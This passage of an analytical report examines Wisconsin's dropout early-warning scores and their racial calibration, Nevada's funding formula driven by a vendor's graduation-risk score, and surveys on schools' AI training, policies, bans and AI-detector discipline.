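Non-White graduates are almost four times as likely as White graduates to have been flagged, simply because many more non-White students have low scores. If a school has 190 tutoring places and fills them from the lowest score up, the places go to everyone with a score of 35, including 40 White students with an 80% chance of graduating. The 250 non-White students with the same 80% chance get none. If the school ranked students by their actual chances instead, the 150 non-White students with a 60% chance would come first, and the 290 students with an 80% chance would share the other 40 places. On average, only about 6 of those would go to White students.

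"Wrong more often" could refer to either of the last two rows, which show opposite patterns. If The Markup's finding is about the share of future graduates who were flagged, it fits easily with the researchers' result. If it is about the share of flags that were wrong, both findings can be true only if flagged White students had much lower scores on average than flagged Black and Hispanic students. The groups also differ, because Perdomo and colleagues count all non-White students together, including Asian students.

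The two complaints also make opposite assumptions about what a flag does. A false alarm harms a student if the label leads staff to expect less of them or treat them worse. Being further down the list harms a student only if the list leads to help. In the invented example, the graduation gap is 10.5 points. If every flag brought help that raised a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, the gap would shrink to 9 points, because non-White students are flagged more often. With the same model and the same errors, the gap would grow to 12 points if every flag instead lowered a student's chance by 5 points.

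Wisconsin's schools used the scores in different ways. According to The Markup, some middle schools in Racine once used them to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student who would have graduated anyway loses little from unnecessary tutoring, but could lose a lot by being taken out of class. A school could also label students as high risk without helping them, if every teacher saw the red labels but only the students at the top of the list got tutoring.

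Perdomo and colleagues say that whoever builds such a system should correct the difference in calibration, and that methods exist for doing so. This would fix the order in which students are prioritized for help, but it wouldn't settle whether the students ranked highest get any useful help.

### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a separate score for each student. They trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used all the data. The other used only facts about the student's school and district, such as average maths scores, spending per student and local incomes, so classmates got practically the same score. They then compared the 11% of students with the lowest scores under each model, the same share that the state labelled red.

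| The lowest-scoring 11% | Model with all the data | Model with school and district data only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores below the state average by | 1.1 SD | 0.7 SD |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

Suppose the state offers help that raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points. The full gain isn't possible for students whose chance is already above 95%, but nearly everyone on both lists is well below that. Each list has about 4,400 students, so helping either one would produce about 220 more graduates and raise the overall graduation rate by just over half a point. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that targeting by school would work as well as targeting by individual score.

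This depends on the help working equally well for everyone on either list. If it works best for students who are close to graduating, the school list could be better. The researchers think students on that list may respond more because their attendance and test scores are higher. If the help works best for those furthest behind, the individual list is better. The individual list is also better if the state wants to reach as many future non-graduates as possible, because it contains about 1,700 of them, compared with 1,400 on the school list.

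School-level data predict graduation well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are heavily segregated by race and income. Even with all the data, the model gave most students in a typical school nearly the same chance of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools graduate only about 70% of their students, roughly the same rate as students with red labels. More than two-thirds of the students in these five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Most of the state's non-graduates attend other schools, but these five account for 10% of them. Raising the five schools' graduation rates to the state average of about 90% would reduce the state's total number of non-graduates by around 7%.

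Targeting schools also allows help that a flag on one student can't trigger, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Its main drawback is overlooking struggling students in successful schools. In the test, a tenth of the students weren't on the school list even though the individual model put their chances of graduating below 90%. The researchers expect these students' schools to have more staff time for them. That is probably true on average, but it may not help a student who is unlike most of her classmates. Kennise Perry, a former student who told The Markup about her sometimes unstable home life, moved from Milwaukee's schools, where about half of students are Black, to suburban Waukesha's, where 6% are. If Waukesha's schools do well overall, a school list would probably have missed her.

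Perdomo and colleagues limit their doubts about individual scores to places like Wisconsin, where high inequality drives the outcomes. In a state whose schools mix rich and poor students, a school's average would reveal much less about any one student, so individual scores would be more useful.

García Mathewson (2023) explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that American law allows a government to treat people differently by race only if its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts sounds like a compelling interest, but that defence is weak if Wisconsin's risk labels don't prevent any. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, used Wisconsin as an example in a report on this problem. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data where that would be enough.

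Using school averages doesn't remove race from the predictions. With only school and district data, Perdomo and colleagues predicted whether a student was White with an error rate of 17%, compared with 25% for guessing without any data. A school-based model would stop treating two classmates differently because of their race, but it would still treat a mostly Black school differently from a mostly White one. That would be welcome if the state gave the school money, but not if the predictions only gave it a bad reputation.

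### What staff, students and the state said

Principals, superintendents and other staff told The Markup they had received little training in how the predictions worked. Sara Croney, who ran the Maple district, said she and her colleagues got the data with no guidance beyond "Figure it out". Staff in the Cudahy district, near Milwaukee, first replied that they hadn't known about the predictions but their counsellors were excited to have them. After reading the findings, the superintendent wrote that they had changed her perspective.

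None of the students Feathers interviewed had known the system existed. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a school in Kenosha, said it made students of colour feel separated from the others. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at Cudahy High School, wrote about their reactions in The Markup in December 2023. Newton, who was working three jobs while earning college credits, argued that a "high risk" label doesn't motivate a student who is already struggling. Townsend thought the state should use the data to improve schools like those she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee. Perdomo and colleagues proposed something similar.

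Townsend also described a counsellor who wouldn't recommend her for advanced classes after a year of uneven grades. Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying both classes. Cudahy had told The Markup that it didn't use the predictions, so they probably had nothing to do with the counsellor's advice. Staff form low expectations without a model too. The students' accounts are evidence of how it feels to learn about the labels, but not of how the labels affected anyone's results. The marking experiments in China partly support the students' worry that a label affects how staff see them, but those experiments didn't involve risk scores.

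The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis wasn't racist but reflected an education system that was, which was why the state needed such tools. In a reply broadcast by PBS Wisconsin, the department agreed that the effect of labels on students was a concern, but said schools have to identify the students who need help before they can give it. "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors," the spokesperson said. This defence is reasonable if a red label reliably brings help, but the state had no power to make schools provide any, and the grants it had wanted for struggling districts were lost in the 2011 budget cuts.

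### After the scores

The department withdrew the scores six months after The Markup's investigation. In its letter to districts, it called this a pause and didn't mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future, and it advised districts to rely on their own data. That will be easier for districts with good data and someone to analyse them.

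In March 2026 the department announced in *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* that on-time graduation had reached a record high in 2024–25, its fourth year of growth. This doesn't show that schools can do without the scores, because most students who graduated on time in 2025 were in ninth grade in 2021–22, and the state was still issuing scores while they were in the grades the system covered. The first ninth-graders to lose their scores are due to graduate in 2027.

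## Nevada's school funding formula: where the cut-off falls

Nevada pays schools more than $3,000 extra for each student whom a predictive model places in the bottom fifth of the state for their chance of graduating on time. Wisconsin gave schools no money for students with a red label. Nevada began phasing in its new funding formula in 2022 and became the first state in the United States to use a predictive model in one. The model belongs to Infinite Campus, the company whose early warning tool Kentucky gives its districts.

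Before the switch, students were eligible for the extra money if their families' incomes qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. According to Nevada Department of Education counts, 271,618 students were eligible in 2022–23. A year later, schools received the money for 63,049 students.

### How a score becomes a payment

WestEd, a research organisation, evaluated the formula for the state in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025). The model takes in about 70 pieces of data on each student, including marks, attendance, behaviour and the family's economic stability. It compares them with past students' records to produce a Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score. On or around 1 October, the department finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth of students and flags everyone at or below it as at risk. The number of students flagged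 determines the payments for the following school year, so that districts can plan their budgets.

The payment is a share, called a weight, of the basic amount the state pays for every student. In fiscal 2025 (the 2024–25 school year), the basic amount was $9,414 and the at-risk weight was 0.35, so the payment was $3,294 per at-risk student. The weight was 0.45 for English learners and 0.12 for gifted students, and special education had its own fund.

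If a student qualifies for more than one of these payments, the school receives only the largest. *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* (Brown and Tonking, 2026) lists the fiscal 2026 payments as $4,244 for an English learner and $3,301 for an at-risk student. A student flagged as at-risk who was also learning English therefore brought a school only $943 more than a flagged classmate who was fluent in English.

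The money goes to districts and schools, which can spend it on free pre-kindergarten, summer classes, reading centres or bonuses to attract teachers, among other things. Flagging a student raises the school's budget but doesn't guarantee that student any help.

### The cut-off, the one-weight rule and the budget

The score put 97,395 students in the bottom fifth for the 2023–24 payments. Of these, 34,346 already received special education or English learner money, which left 63,049. State law set the size of the group at a fifth, so a better or worse model would have flagged about as many students, though not necessarily the same ones. The department's table doesn't show whether the earlier count of 271,618 left out students with another weight. If it did, the cut-off accounts for the whole drop to 63,049.

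The at-risk budget also nearly tripled in the same year, from $66.9 million to $197.8 million. To separate the effects of these changes, the table shows what each combination would have paid.

| Students who draw the money | Budget | Payment per student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 271,618 eligible by family income | $66.9 million (actual, 2022–23) | $246 |
| 271,618 eligible by family income | $197.8 million | $728 |
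| 63,049 funded by score | $66.9 million | $1,062 |
| 97,395 flagged, without the one-weight rule | $197.8 million | $2,031 |
| 63,049 funded by score | $197.8 million (actual, 2023–24) | $3,138 |

The payment per student grew almost thirteenfold. The larger budget multiplied it by 3.0 and the shorter list by 4.3.

The first row supports the case for the shorter list, since a school with 100 eligible students got about $24,600, which doesn't pay for a teacher. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises the state on the formula, considered the old measure too broad. Paying the full 2023–24 amount for everyone on the old list would have cost about $850 million.

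The larger budget also offset most of the losses from the change. A district gained from the switch if the score funded more than about 8% of the students who had been eligible by income. If the budget had stayed at $66.9 million and every eligible student had drawn the same amount, the threshold would have been 23%. Only Clark County (which includes Las Vegas), Washoe County (which includes Reno) and tiny Lander County would have passed it, and the other 14 districts would have lost money. With the larger budget, only Churchill, Elko and Humboldt got less than the year before, and all three had been getting more per student than the state average.

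### Who is in the bottom fifth

In 2023–24 the score flagged 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. It flagged 24% of boys and 17% of girls. Tanner and colleagues compared the flagged students with everyone else on several measures of need:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Statewide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free or reduced-price lunch | 96% | 79% | 82% |
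| Direct certification | 74% | 34% | 42% |
| Learning English | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Special education plan | 20% | 11% | 13% |
| Lowest level on the state English test | 60% | 26% | 34% |
| Lowest level on the state maths test | 70% | 32% | 41% |

Direct certification gives a child free lunches automatically when records show that the family already receives certain public benefits. It covers fewer students than lunch eligibility as a whole. Because 82% of students are eligible, eligibility alone does little to identify those who need help most.

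Racial differences in flags mean something different in Nevada than in Wisconsin, because a false alarm in Nevada brings a school money. Flagging Black students more often therefore sends more money to the schools they attend, though the label could still lower a teacher's expectations. The evaluation doesn't report the racial make-up of students with direct certification, so we can't tell from it whether the score favours Black students' schools more than a poverty measure would.

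It also doesn't test the model. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the score targets need more precisely than broad categories do, but only if it accurately identifies the risk of not graduating. The overlaps in the table make that assumption plausible, since the flagged students clearly struggle more than others, but they don't show how many flagged students would have graduated anyway or whether the score is equally accurate for each group.

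The only published figure on graduation comes from the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025), which reported that the graduation rate of at-risk students rose from 24% to 63% between two graduating classes. Tanner attributed the rise to twice as many students being flagged in the later class. Flagging more students does bring in some who are more likely to graduate. But if the number had exactly doubled and the original group still graduated at 24%, the combined rate would have been only 62% even if every added student graduated. Something else probably changed too, such as the model or the kind of student it flagged.

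### Students moving in and out

The statewide count of funded students barely moved between October 2022 and October 2023, but which students it included changed a great deal. Tanner and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the state had used direct certification instead.

| Change from 2022–23 to 2023–24 | GRAD score | Direct certification (hypothetical) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students eligible at the start | 63,047 | 149,340 |
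| Lost eligibility | 47% | 28% |
| Lost it because their score or benefit status changed | 27% | 12–14% |
| Gained eligibility, as a share of the starting count | 43% | 24% |
| Net change | −3.6% | −4.0% |

(The range arises because the evaluation's main text and its appendix swap two of the figures.)

The count changed much more in individual districts than it did statewide. Washoe's fell by 36%, from 5,057 to 3,224, while under direct certification it would have fallen by 7%. Direct certification would have given a steadier count in 8 of the 11 districts and charter groups that the evaluation could compare. In Clark, the count would have fallen by 5% under direct certification but barely changed under the score. The largest swings were at individual schools. In the department's records, the payment to one charter school, Democracy Prep, rose from about $609,000 to $1.63 million in a year,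 while Beacon Academy's fell from $527,000 to $171,000. Swings this large make it hard for a school to hire a reading specialist, because the money may be gone the next year.

One problem is that the cut-off is relative. If scores fall in Clark, which has more than two-thirds of Nevada's students, the cut-off falls with them. Some students in Washoe will then no longer count as at risk, even though their own scores haven't changed.

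The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now argues in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026) that the formula punishes success. It points out that nearly 17,000 students lost their at-risk status because of their scores and says that students can lose the resources that helped them. The number matches the evaluation's, but it doesn't support the argument. The October 2023 scores used data from the 2022–23 school year, and the first payments based on the score didn't arrive until 2023–24, so those payments couldn't have moved the students out of the bottom fifth.

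The objection is stronger for later years. If a school uses the money to get a student back on track, the student's score should rise, which would end the payment. In *Recommendations for Weighted Student Count Approaches*, Brown and Tonking (2026) ask whether such students need continued support to keep up their progress, and whether volatility is inherent in a narrow definition of need. The advocates also describe a homeless student who didn't qualify after a principal had worked hard to keep them on track.

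### Clark County's $36 million

Educate Nevada Now also reports that Clark lost $36 million in 2025–26 as a "complicated AI-driven formula" classified thousands of students as ineligible. District and state figures support the amount. Clark County School District's *2025-26 School Budgets* (2025) gives a shortfall of $36,213,291 against the district's own projection. State records show that Clark received $173,983,217 in 2024–25, and the district budgeted $137,310,190 for 2025–26, a fall of $36.7 million. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported a drop of about $50 million, but that was for the district's whole at-risk fund of $228 million, which was bigger than the year's state payment, probably because it included money carried over.

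The cause is less clear than the advocates suggest. These are the statewide figures:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students flagged | 94,673 | 95,477 |
| Flagged students who drew at-risk money | 60,727 | 50,970 |
| Share of flagged students who drew it | 64% | 53% |
| Total payments | $200.1 million | $168.3 million |

Schools lost money because many more of the flagged students already had a larger funding weight. The score flagged slightly more students than the year before, so neither the fixed one-fifth cut-off nor a fall in the number of struggling students explains the loss. The model contributed by flagging a different mix of students, but this wouldn't have cost schools anything without the rule that each student gets only one weight. Clark attributed the loss to "eligibility changes", and Brown and Tonking don't explain why more of the flagged students had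 a larger weight.

The changes affected districts differently. At $3,301 per student, Clark's budget would fund about 41,600 students, roughly 11,000 fewer than the year before. Brown and Tonking's figures imply that Washoe's count rose by about 40% in the same year, after falling by more than a third the year before.

Clark used central funds to make up the difference, so its schools kept the at-risk money they had planned for. A district with a few hundred flagged students has less central money to draw on.

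### The vendor's secret

Infinite Campus owns the model, and the public can't see how it turns 70 pieces of data into a score. In testimony to the Commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024) reported that principals didn't understand the formula or find it particularly useful. One principal had noticed two students with identical factors, a boy who received the weight and a girl who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the principal may not have seen everything the model used. But the score flags boys more often, and the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records a discussion of the legal and ethical concerns about using gender in a proprietary algorithm.

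Secrecy causes practical problems even if the model is fair. A school that loses $400,000 can't check whether the score was wrong. If a district's count swings by a third, officials can't easily tell whether its students changed or the company updated its model. One argument for secrecy is that a low score brings money, so schools could use a published formula to see which records to let worsen.

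Commission members have asked for work on a simpler index that would use fewer variables and come close to the score's accuracy. The German study of jobseekers, in which a one-page decision tree did nearly as well as a complex model, suggests that little accuracy might be lost. Other replacements could flag fewer students than the score does. A State Board of Education subcommittee looked at four models that would flag between about 10% and 20% of some 120,000 students with direct certification, or about 12,000 to 24,000 students, according to the Nevada Department of Education (2025).

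Educate Nevada Now prefers direct certification itself, which any family or school can verify. It estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 students would qualify. Tanner and colleagues put the number at 143,433 for 2023–24, after leaving out students with a larger weight. Divided among that many students, the fiscal 2025 budget would have come to about $1,400 each instead of $3,294. Paying them all $3,294 would have cost about $470 million. Educate Nevada Now accepts that the state may not be able to afford this at once and wants funding to build up over time. Until then, using direct certification would give more schools steadier but much smaller sums.

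### Smaller gains in the lowest-rated schools

By spring 2026, no one had shown whether the at-risk money improves results. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 3 April record that its at-risk group was still waiting for data on this. The closest evidence concerns a different Nevada programme, which gives extra support to schools rated one star out of five. Tanner and colleagues compared schools just below the one-star cut-off with those just above it, as researchers did with Wisconsin's labels.

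| Effect of a one-star rating on test scores | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All students, statewide | +0.09 SD (not significant) | +0.15 SD |
| All students, Clark | +0.33 SD | +0.29 SD |
| Flagged students, Clark | +0.20 SD | +0.08 SD (not significant) |

The evaluation tests significance at the loose 10% level, and only the 0.33 result is certain to pass a stricter test. Flagged students in Clark's one-star schools seem to have gained less than their classmates, so the support probably widened the gap inside those schools even though both groups did better. Tanner and colleagues suggest that whole-school programmes may do less for the students who struggle most, or that these students were already getting help elsewhere.

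Across the whole district, the maths gap may have stayed about the same, though the English gap would still have widened. Statewide, 39% of flagged students attend one-star schools, compared with 19% of other students. If Clark is similar, the support reaches flagged students about twice as often. In maths it helps them about half as much, since unflagged students must have gained roughly 0.4 SD for the average gain to be 0.33 SD, so the two differences roughly cancel out. This is a rough calculation because the effects apply only to schools near the cut-off.

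### What the state decided in 2026

The Commission backed several changes in 2026, but it can only recommend them. On 20 February it voted to let students draw more than one weight, excluding special education, if the state provides new money. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Minutes Summary* (2026) also mentions a possible discount where services for English learners and at-risk students overlap. Letting students draw every weight, including special education, would cost $202 million a year. Without new money, the state would have to cut the basic amount for every student by 4%, or nearly halve the at-risk payment and make smaller cuts to the other weights.

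On 3 April the Commission voted unanimously to count students once, in the current school year, and use that count for both basic and weighted funding. This would stop the state paying for students who have left. About one in six of the students funded in 2023–24 had graduated or otherwise left Nevada's public schools by that October. But the change wouldn't smooth out the swings in the at-risk count. Brown and Tonking had modelled a two-year average that would have smoothed them, at a cost of about $16 million in fiscal 2026. They recommended, however, that the state keep using the previous year's count.

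Falling enrolment took up much of the rest of the year. In September the governor approved emergency money for districts losing students, as Hernandez (2026) reported in *Lombardo approves emergency funding for districts struggling with enrollment dips*. In November state and district officials were proposing changes to the formula to make funding more stable for such districts, according to Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

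In March 2024, the Nevada Commission on School Funding voted to take the fixed fifth out of the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of at-risk students every two years. The fifth was still in the law in May 2026, when the Commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed it among four possible topics for the one bill the Commission may put to the 2027 legislature. At fiscal 2026 rates, flagging one more percentage point of students would cost about $8 million a year, if the share of them who already had a larger weight were the same as among students flagged now.

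## Surveys and usage records on training, rules and devices

In the calculation with two invented schools, school B gained less from the same model because its staff used the score less and followed up on fewer flags. Surveys can show whether real rich and poor schools differ in this way. Most recent surveys cover generative AI, such as chatbots, but many of the same schools also use predictive models. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) surveyed 806 American teachers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and 61% said their school used student data to predict things like who might drop out or who was ready for college.

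### How much support schools give

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of how American schools support the use of AI. The survey went by email to principals at more than 70,000 schools between December 2025 and February 2026, and 1,254 took part. Of their schools, 1,085 were public, including 87 charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), 143 were private and 26 were of another or unclear type.

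The principals reported that generative AI had spread much faster than the support for using it. Teachers were using it in 6% of schools in June 2022 and in 90% by June 2025. By then, 64% of schools had given staff at least some training in it, but 58% had no written AI policy and 76% had no licence for an AI tutoring program.

To compare schools, Campos and Singleton built an index from seven parts:

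| Part of the index | What raises a school's score |
| --- | --- |
| Written policy | Having one, and covering at least three of five topics such as privacy and plagiarism |
| Student use | Encouraging it with clear rules |
| Teacher use | Teachers having started early |
| Principal's own use | Using AI for more of four office tasks |
| Future plans | Expecting extensive use within three years |
| AI tutoring | Holding a licence |
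| Staff training | Having had it, with more credit for better or wider training |

They put the seven parts on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the result so that its standard deviation was 1.

| Comparison | Difference on the index |
| --- | --- |
| A public school 1 SD more disadvantaged than another | about 0.1 SD lower |
| The same comparison across several measures of disadvantage | 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower |
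| Charter instead of traditional public school | 0.24 SD lower (0.33 after adjustment) |
| Private instead of traditional public school | 0.44 SD lower (0.39 after adjustment) |

The adjusted figures compare schools in the same state with similar neighbourhood incomes and racial make-up.

The disadvantage gap is small. A difference of 0.1 SD would move a school from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 46th. Disadvantage accounts for only about 1% of the variation between schools, so two equally poor schools will usually differ far more than the average poor school differs from the average rich one. The shortfalls of charter and private schools are larger, enough to move a school from the 50th percentile to about the 37th and 35th, respectively. Private schools mostly serve better-off families, so if the index measures something that helps students learn, their shortfall would tend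 to narrow the usual gap between richer and poorer students.

The index Campos and Singleton use describes what adults in a school do and plan, and they have no data linking it to learning. Three of its parts (teachers' use, the principal's use and future plans) are closer to enthusiasm than to support. A principal who discourages chatbots because of the Turkish trial, in which students with a plain chatbot did worse on a later exam, will score lower than one who encourages them. Campos and Singleton report that the gaps remain when they use only the policy, tutoring licence and training parts. They also acknowledge that a low score may reflect a school's priorities rather than a lack of means.

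### Checking who answered the survey

Fewer than 2% of the principals answered, so those who did may have been unusual. Weighting the answers can correct for differences that appear in public records, such as a school's poverty rate, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a principal's interest in AI.

To test whether keen principals were distorting the results, Campos and Singleton randomised how much they paid for responses. Without a guaranteed payment, 1.3% of principals responded. A guaranteed $5 raised the rate to about 1.8%, and $10 or $20 raised it to about 1.9%. Because the offers were random, the extra respondents in the paid groups must be people who wouldn't have answered without a guaranteed payment. Any distortion should have changed the gaps as these more reluctant principals joined, but the gaps for disadvantaged, charter and private schools were about the same in all three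 groups.

This is a better check than most surveys have, but it only compares principals who answered without payment with those who answered for $5 or $20, and more than 98% of principals did not answer even in the best-paid groups. Splitting 1,254 responses three ways also makes each group's estimate imprecise, so the check could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

### Why some schools give more support

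Principals who believed that AI had improved learning at their school scored about 0.5 SD higher on the index. Schools where enthusiastic teachers had led AI adoption scored about 0.2 SD higher, and the 13% of schools that had spent federal pandemic relief money on AI scored about 0.25 SD higher. The barriers that principals named, such as cost, teachers' lack of skill and student misuse, hardly predicted the score.

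Principals of poor schools were about as likely as others to have the beliefs and budgets that go with a high score, so these factors did not explain the gap between richer and poorer schools. District size explained part of it. Once Campos and Singleton accounted for district size, the disadvantage gap among traditional public schools shrank by a little over a third, from 0.11 to 0.07 SD. Spending per student made little further difference.

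One plausible reason is that a large district can write one policy, sign one contract and train teachers from many schools together, while a small district has to do the same work for only a few schools. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, therefore suggests that making principals more enthusiastic or giving them more money to spend is unlikely to reduce the gap by itself. However, almost two-thirds of the gap remains unexplained, and the estimate of larger districts' support for AI is imprecise.

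Campos and Singleton also give a theoretical reason to expect even small differences in support to matter more over time. They write a school's benefit from well-supported AI as B(I, z), where I is the level of support and z is the quality of the AI, and assume that

∂²B / ∂I∂z > 0

An improvement in the AI therefore helps a school more when the school gives more support, just as a better predictive model helped school A more in the earlier calculation.

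The assumption comes from economic research on earlier technologies. As evidence for it, Campos and Singleton report that a school one standard deviation higher on the index was 11.7 percentage points more likely to have a principal who saw improvements in learning. But a principal who likes AI will probably invest in it and also judge its results favorably. The assumption could also fail for some tools, since an AI tutor that can keep students working without a teacher's help might be most useful to the schools with the least support.

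### Training by district poverty

RAND, a research organisation, found larger differences in its 2023–24 survey. In the highest-poverty schools, 13% of principals said their school or district had provided guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the lowest-poverty schools. Teachers and principals in higher-poverty schools were also less likely to use AI.

In fall 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to K-12 Dive. About 300 districts responded to the survey (eSchool News, 2025). Based on the districts' plans, RAND projected that by fall 2025 nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained their teachers, but only six in ten high-poverty districts would have (Education Week, 2025). The gap would have grown from 28 points to nearly 40, even though both groups would have provided more training. This projection depends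 on districts carrying out their plans, which may be harder for those short of staff.

RAND's 28 points and Campos and Singleton's 0.1 SD differ less than they appear to. RAND compared districts at opposite ends of the poverty scale, while 0.1 SD is the difference for a single step along it. The index would be about 0.25 SD lower at a school where 90% of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches than at one where 20% do. The index also averages training with six other things, some of which may differ less between rich and poor schools.

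None of these surveys measures how good the training is, and their figures for how many teachers have had any differ. In *Up in the Air* (Dwyer and Laird, 2024), 80% of 460 teachers surveyed in late 2023 said they had received formal training on AI policies and procedures. In the summer 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues, only 48% said they had received training covering their school's rules on teachers' use of AI. Training is unlikely to have become that much less common while districts were rushing to provide it. The second question was narrower and the two surveys used different samples, so differences between groups within one survey are more reliable than changes between surveys.

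In 2025, only 17% of teachers said their training had covered how to check an AI system, for instance by reviewing the grades it gives. The Greek teachers who let a wrong mark stand needed this training. An executive order of April 2025 called for comprehensive AI training for teachers and gave it priority in some federal grants (Heubeck, 2026, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*). Districts with someone to write grant applications will presumably get this money more easily.

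### Who obeys a ban

A school rule on AI can affect groups differently even when it is the same for everyone. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) tested this in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* with 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school. They randomly assigned each student to imagine a course that allowed AI or one that banned it, then asked whether the student would use AI in that course.

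| | Would use AI if allowed | Would use AI if banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |
| Difference | 4.5 points | 21.1 points |

A ban reduced intended use by 37 points among women and 21 among men. The difference was largest among students with the best admission grades, where women said they wouldn't use AI under a ban. Men said they would, whatever their grades. Only 55% of the students gave a valid admission grade, so the result for women with the best grades is based on a smaller group.

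Part of the explanation may be what students consider cheating. Among men, 88% disagreed that using AI as a learning aid was cheating, compared with 77% of women. For course assignments, the figures were 64% and 50%. Men were also more likely to keep trying when the AI's first answer wasn't what they wanted (71% against 55%).

Because the rule each student saw was chosen at random, the ban did cause the difference in their answers. But the course was imaginary. In a real one, some men who said they would break the rule might obey it because their degree was at stake, and some women who said they would obey might break it the night before a deadline.

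Women could lose or gain by obeying the ban, depending on how the course is assessed. If AI makes coursework look better and the grade depends on coursework, students who break the rule will get higher marks. If the grade depends on a supervised exam, they may do worse, as the plain chatbot's users did in the Turkish trial.

Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate invented candidates for an entry-level job. The managers rated women with top grades 7.6% higher if they also had AI skills, but gave men with top grades no such premium. This suggests that the women most likely to avoid AI under a ban are those who would gain most from learning to use it. A course that allowed AI with clear rules would avoid the problem, since nearly as many women as men said they would then use it.

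American students also respond to bans unevenly. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont. They rated themselves 39 points less likely to use AI under an explicit ban than with no restrictions, and the size of this drop varied by race and field of study. About 19% said the AI rules in their courses were unclear, and only 31% knew how to cite AI properly. Students who misunderstand a rule can break it without meaning to, so vague rules are hardest on those who don't feel able to ask about them.

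### Detectors and discipline

Schools that restrict AI need a way to tell who has used it. In Dwyer and Laird's 2023 survey, 68% of teachers said they regularly used a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

AI detectors miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some students' own work. Some research has found that they are more likely to wrongly flag English learners, according to Education Week (2024). This is model bias, and a model audit could find it. But a detector that was equally accurate for everyone could still harm some groups more, because some groups' teachers use detectors more often. Among licensed special education teachers, 76% used a detector regularly, compared with 62% of other teachers.

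The table separates the two effects for a student who writes 20 essays a year without using AI. The shares of teachers come from the survey, and the error rates are invented.

| Student | Teachers who use a detector | Honest essays it wrongly flags | Expected false flags a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taught by general teachers | 62% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Taught by special education teachers | 76% | 2% | 0.30 |
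| English learner taught by general teachers | 62% | 4% | 0.50 |

The second student faces about a fifth more false flags than the first, though the detector treats them identically. For the third student, the model's bias doubles the number. Many students with disabilities have both kinds of teacher, so the second effect would usually be smaller than in the table.

Whether a flag leads to punishment depends partly on the teacher's judgement. Only 28% of teachers in the 2023 survey had received guidance on how to respond when they suspected misuse. In the 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues, 15% said their training had covered this. In 2023, 40% of teachers agreed that a student at their school had got into trouble for how they responded to an accusation of misuse.

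Teachers who regularly used a detector were more likely to say that a student at their school had got into trouble over AI (72% compared with 48%). The detector may have caused the trouble, but schools with a lot of cheating would also have more reason to use one. Teachers at schools that banned AI were more likely to distrust students' work than those at schools that allowed AI (69% compared with 48%). They also reported more discipline, though that difference was not statistically significant.

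In 2023–24, 64% of teachers said that at least one student at their school had got into trouble over AI, up from 48% the year before. Laird and colleagues found no significant increase in penalties since then. These figures are of little use for working out who gets punished. Even if every student faces the same risk, a school of 2,000 will almost always have at least one case, while a small school may have none. To learn whether disabled, Black or English-learning students are punished more often, researchers would need the number of cases and students in each group.

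Surveys show more exposure among disabled students. In 2025, 73% of students with a disability plan had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of other students, and half did so at least once a week, compared with 30%. They were also more worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly (39% against 25%), and they are more likely to have a teacher who uses an AI detector. If many of them use AI to cope with reading or writing difficulties, a strict rule affects them more.

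The evidence on race is more indirect. LAist reported the Center's 2023 warning that school technology threatened the civil rights of students with disabilities, LGBTQ students and students of colour. The Center's 2024 argument about race and AI-related discipline is based on device use. Nearly half of teachers agreed that students who use school-provided devices are more likely to get into trouble over AI, and earlier research by the Center had found that Black, Hispanic, rural and low-income students rely on such devices more. The argument is plausible, but its first step relies on teachers' opinions rather than a count of cases.

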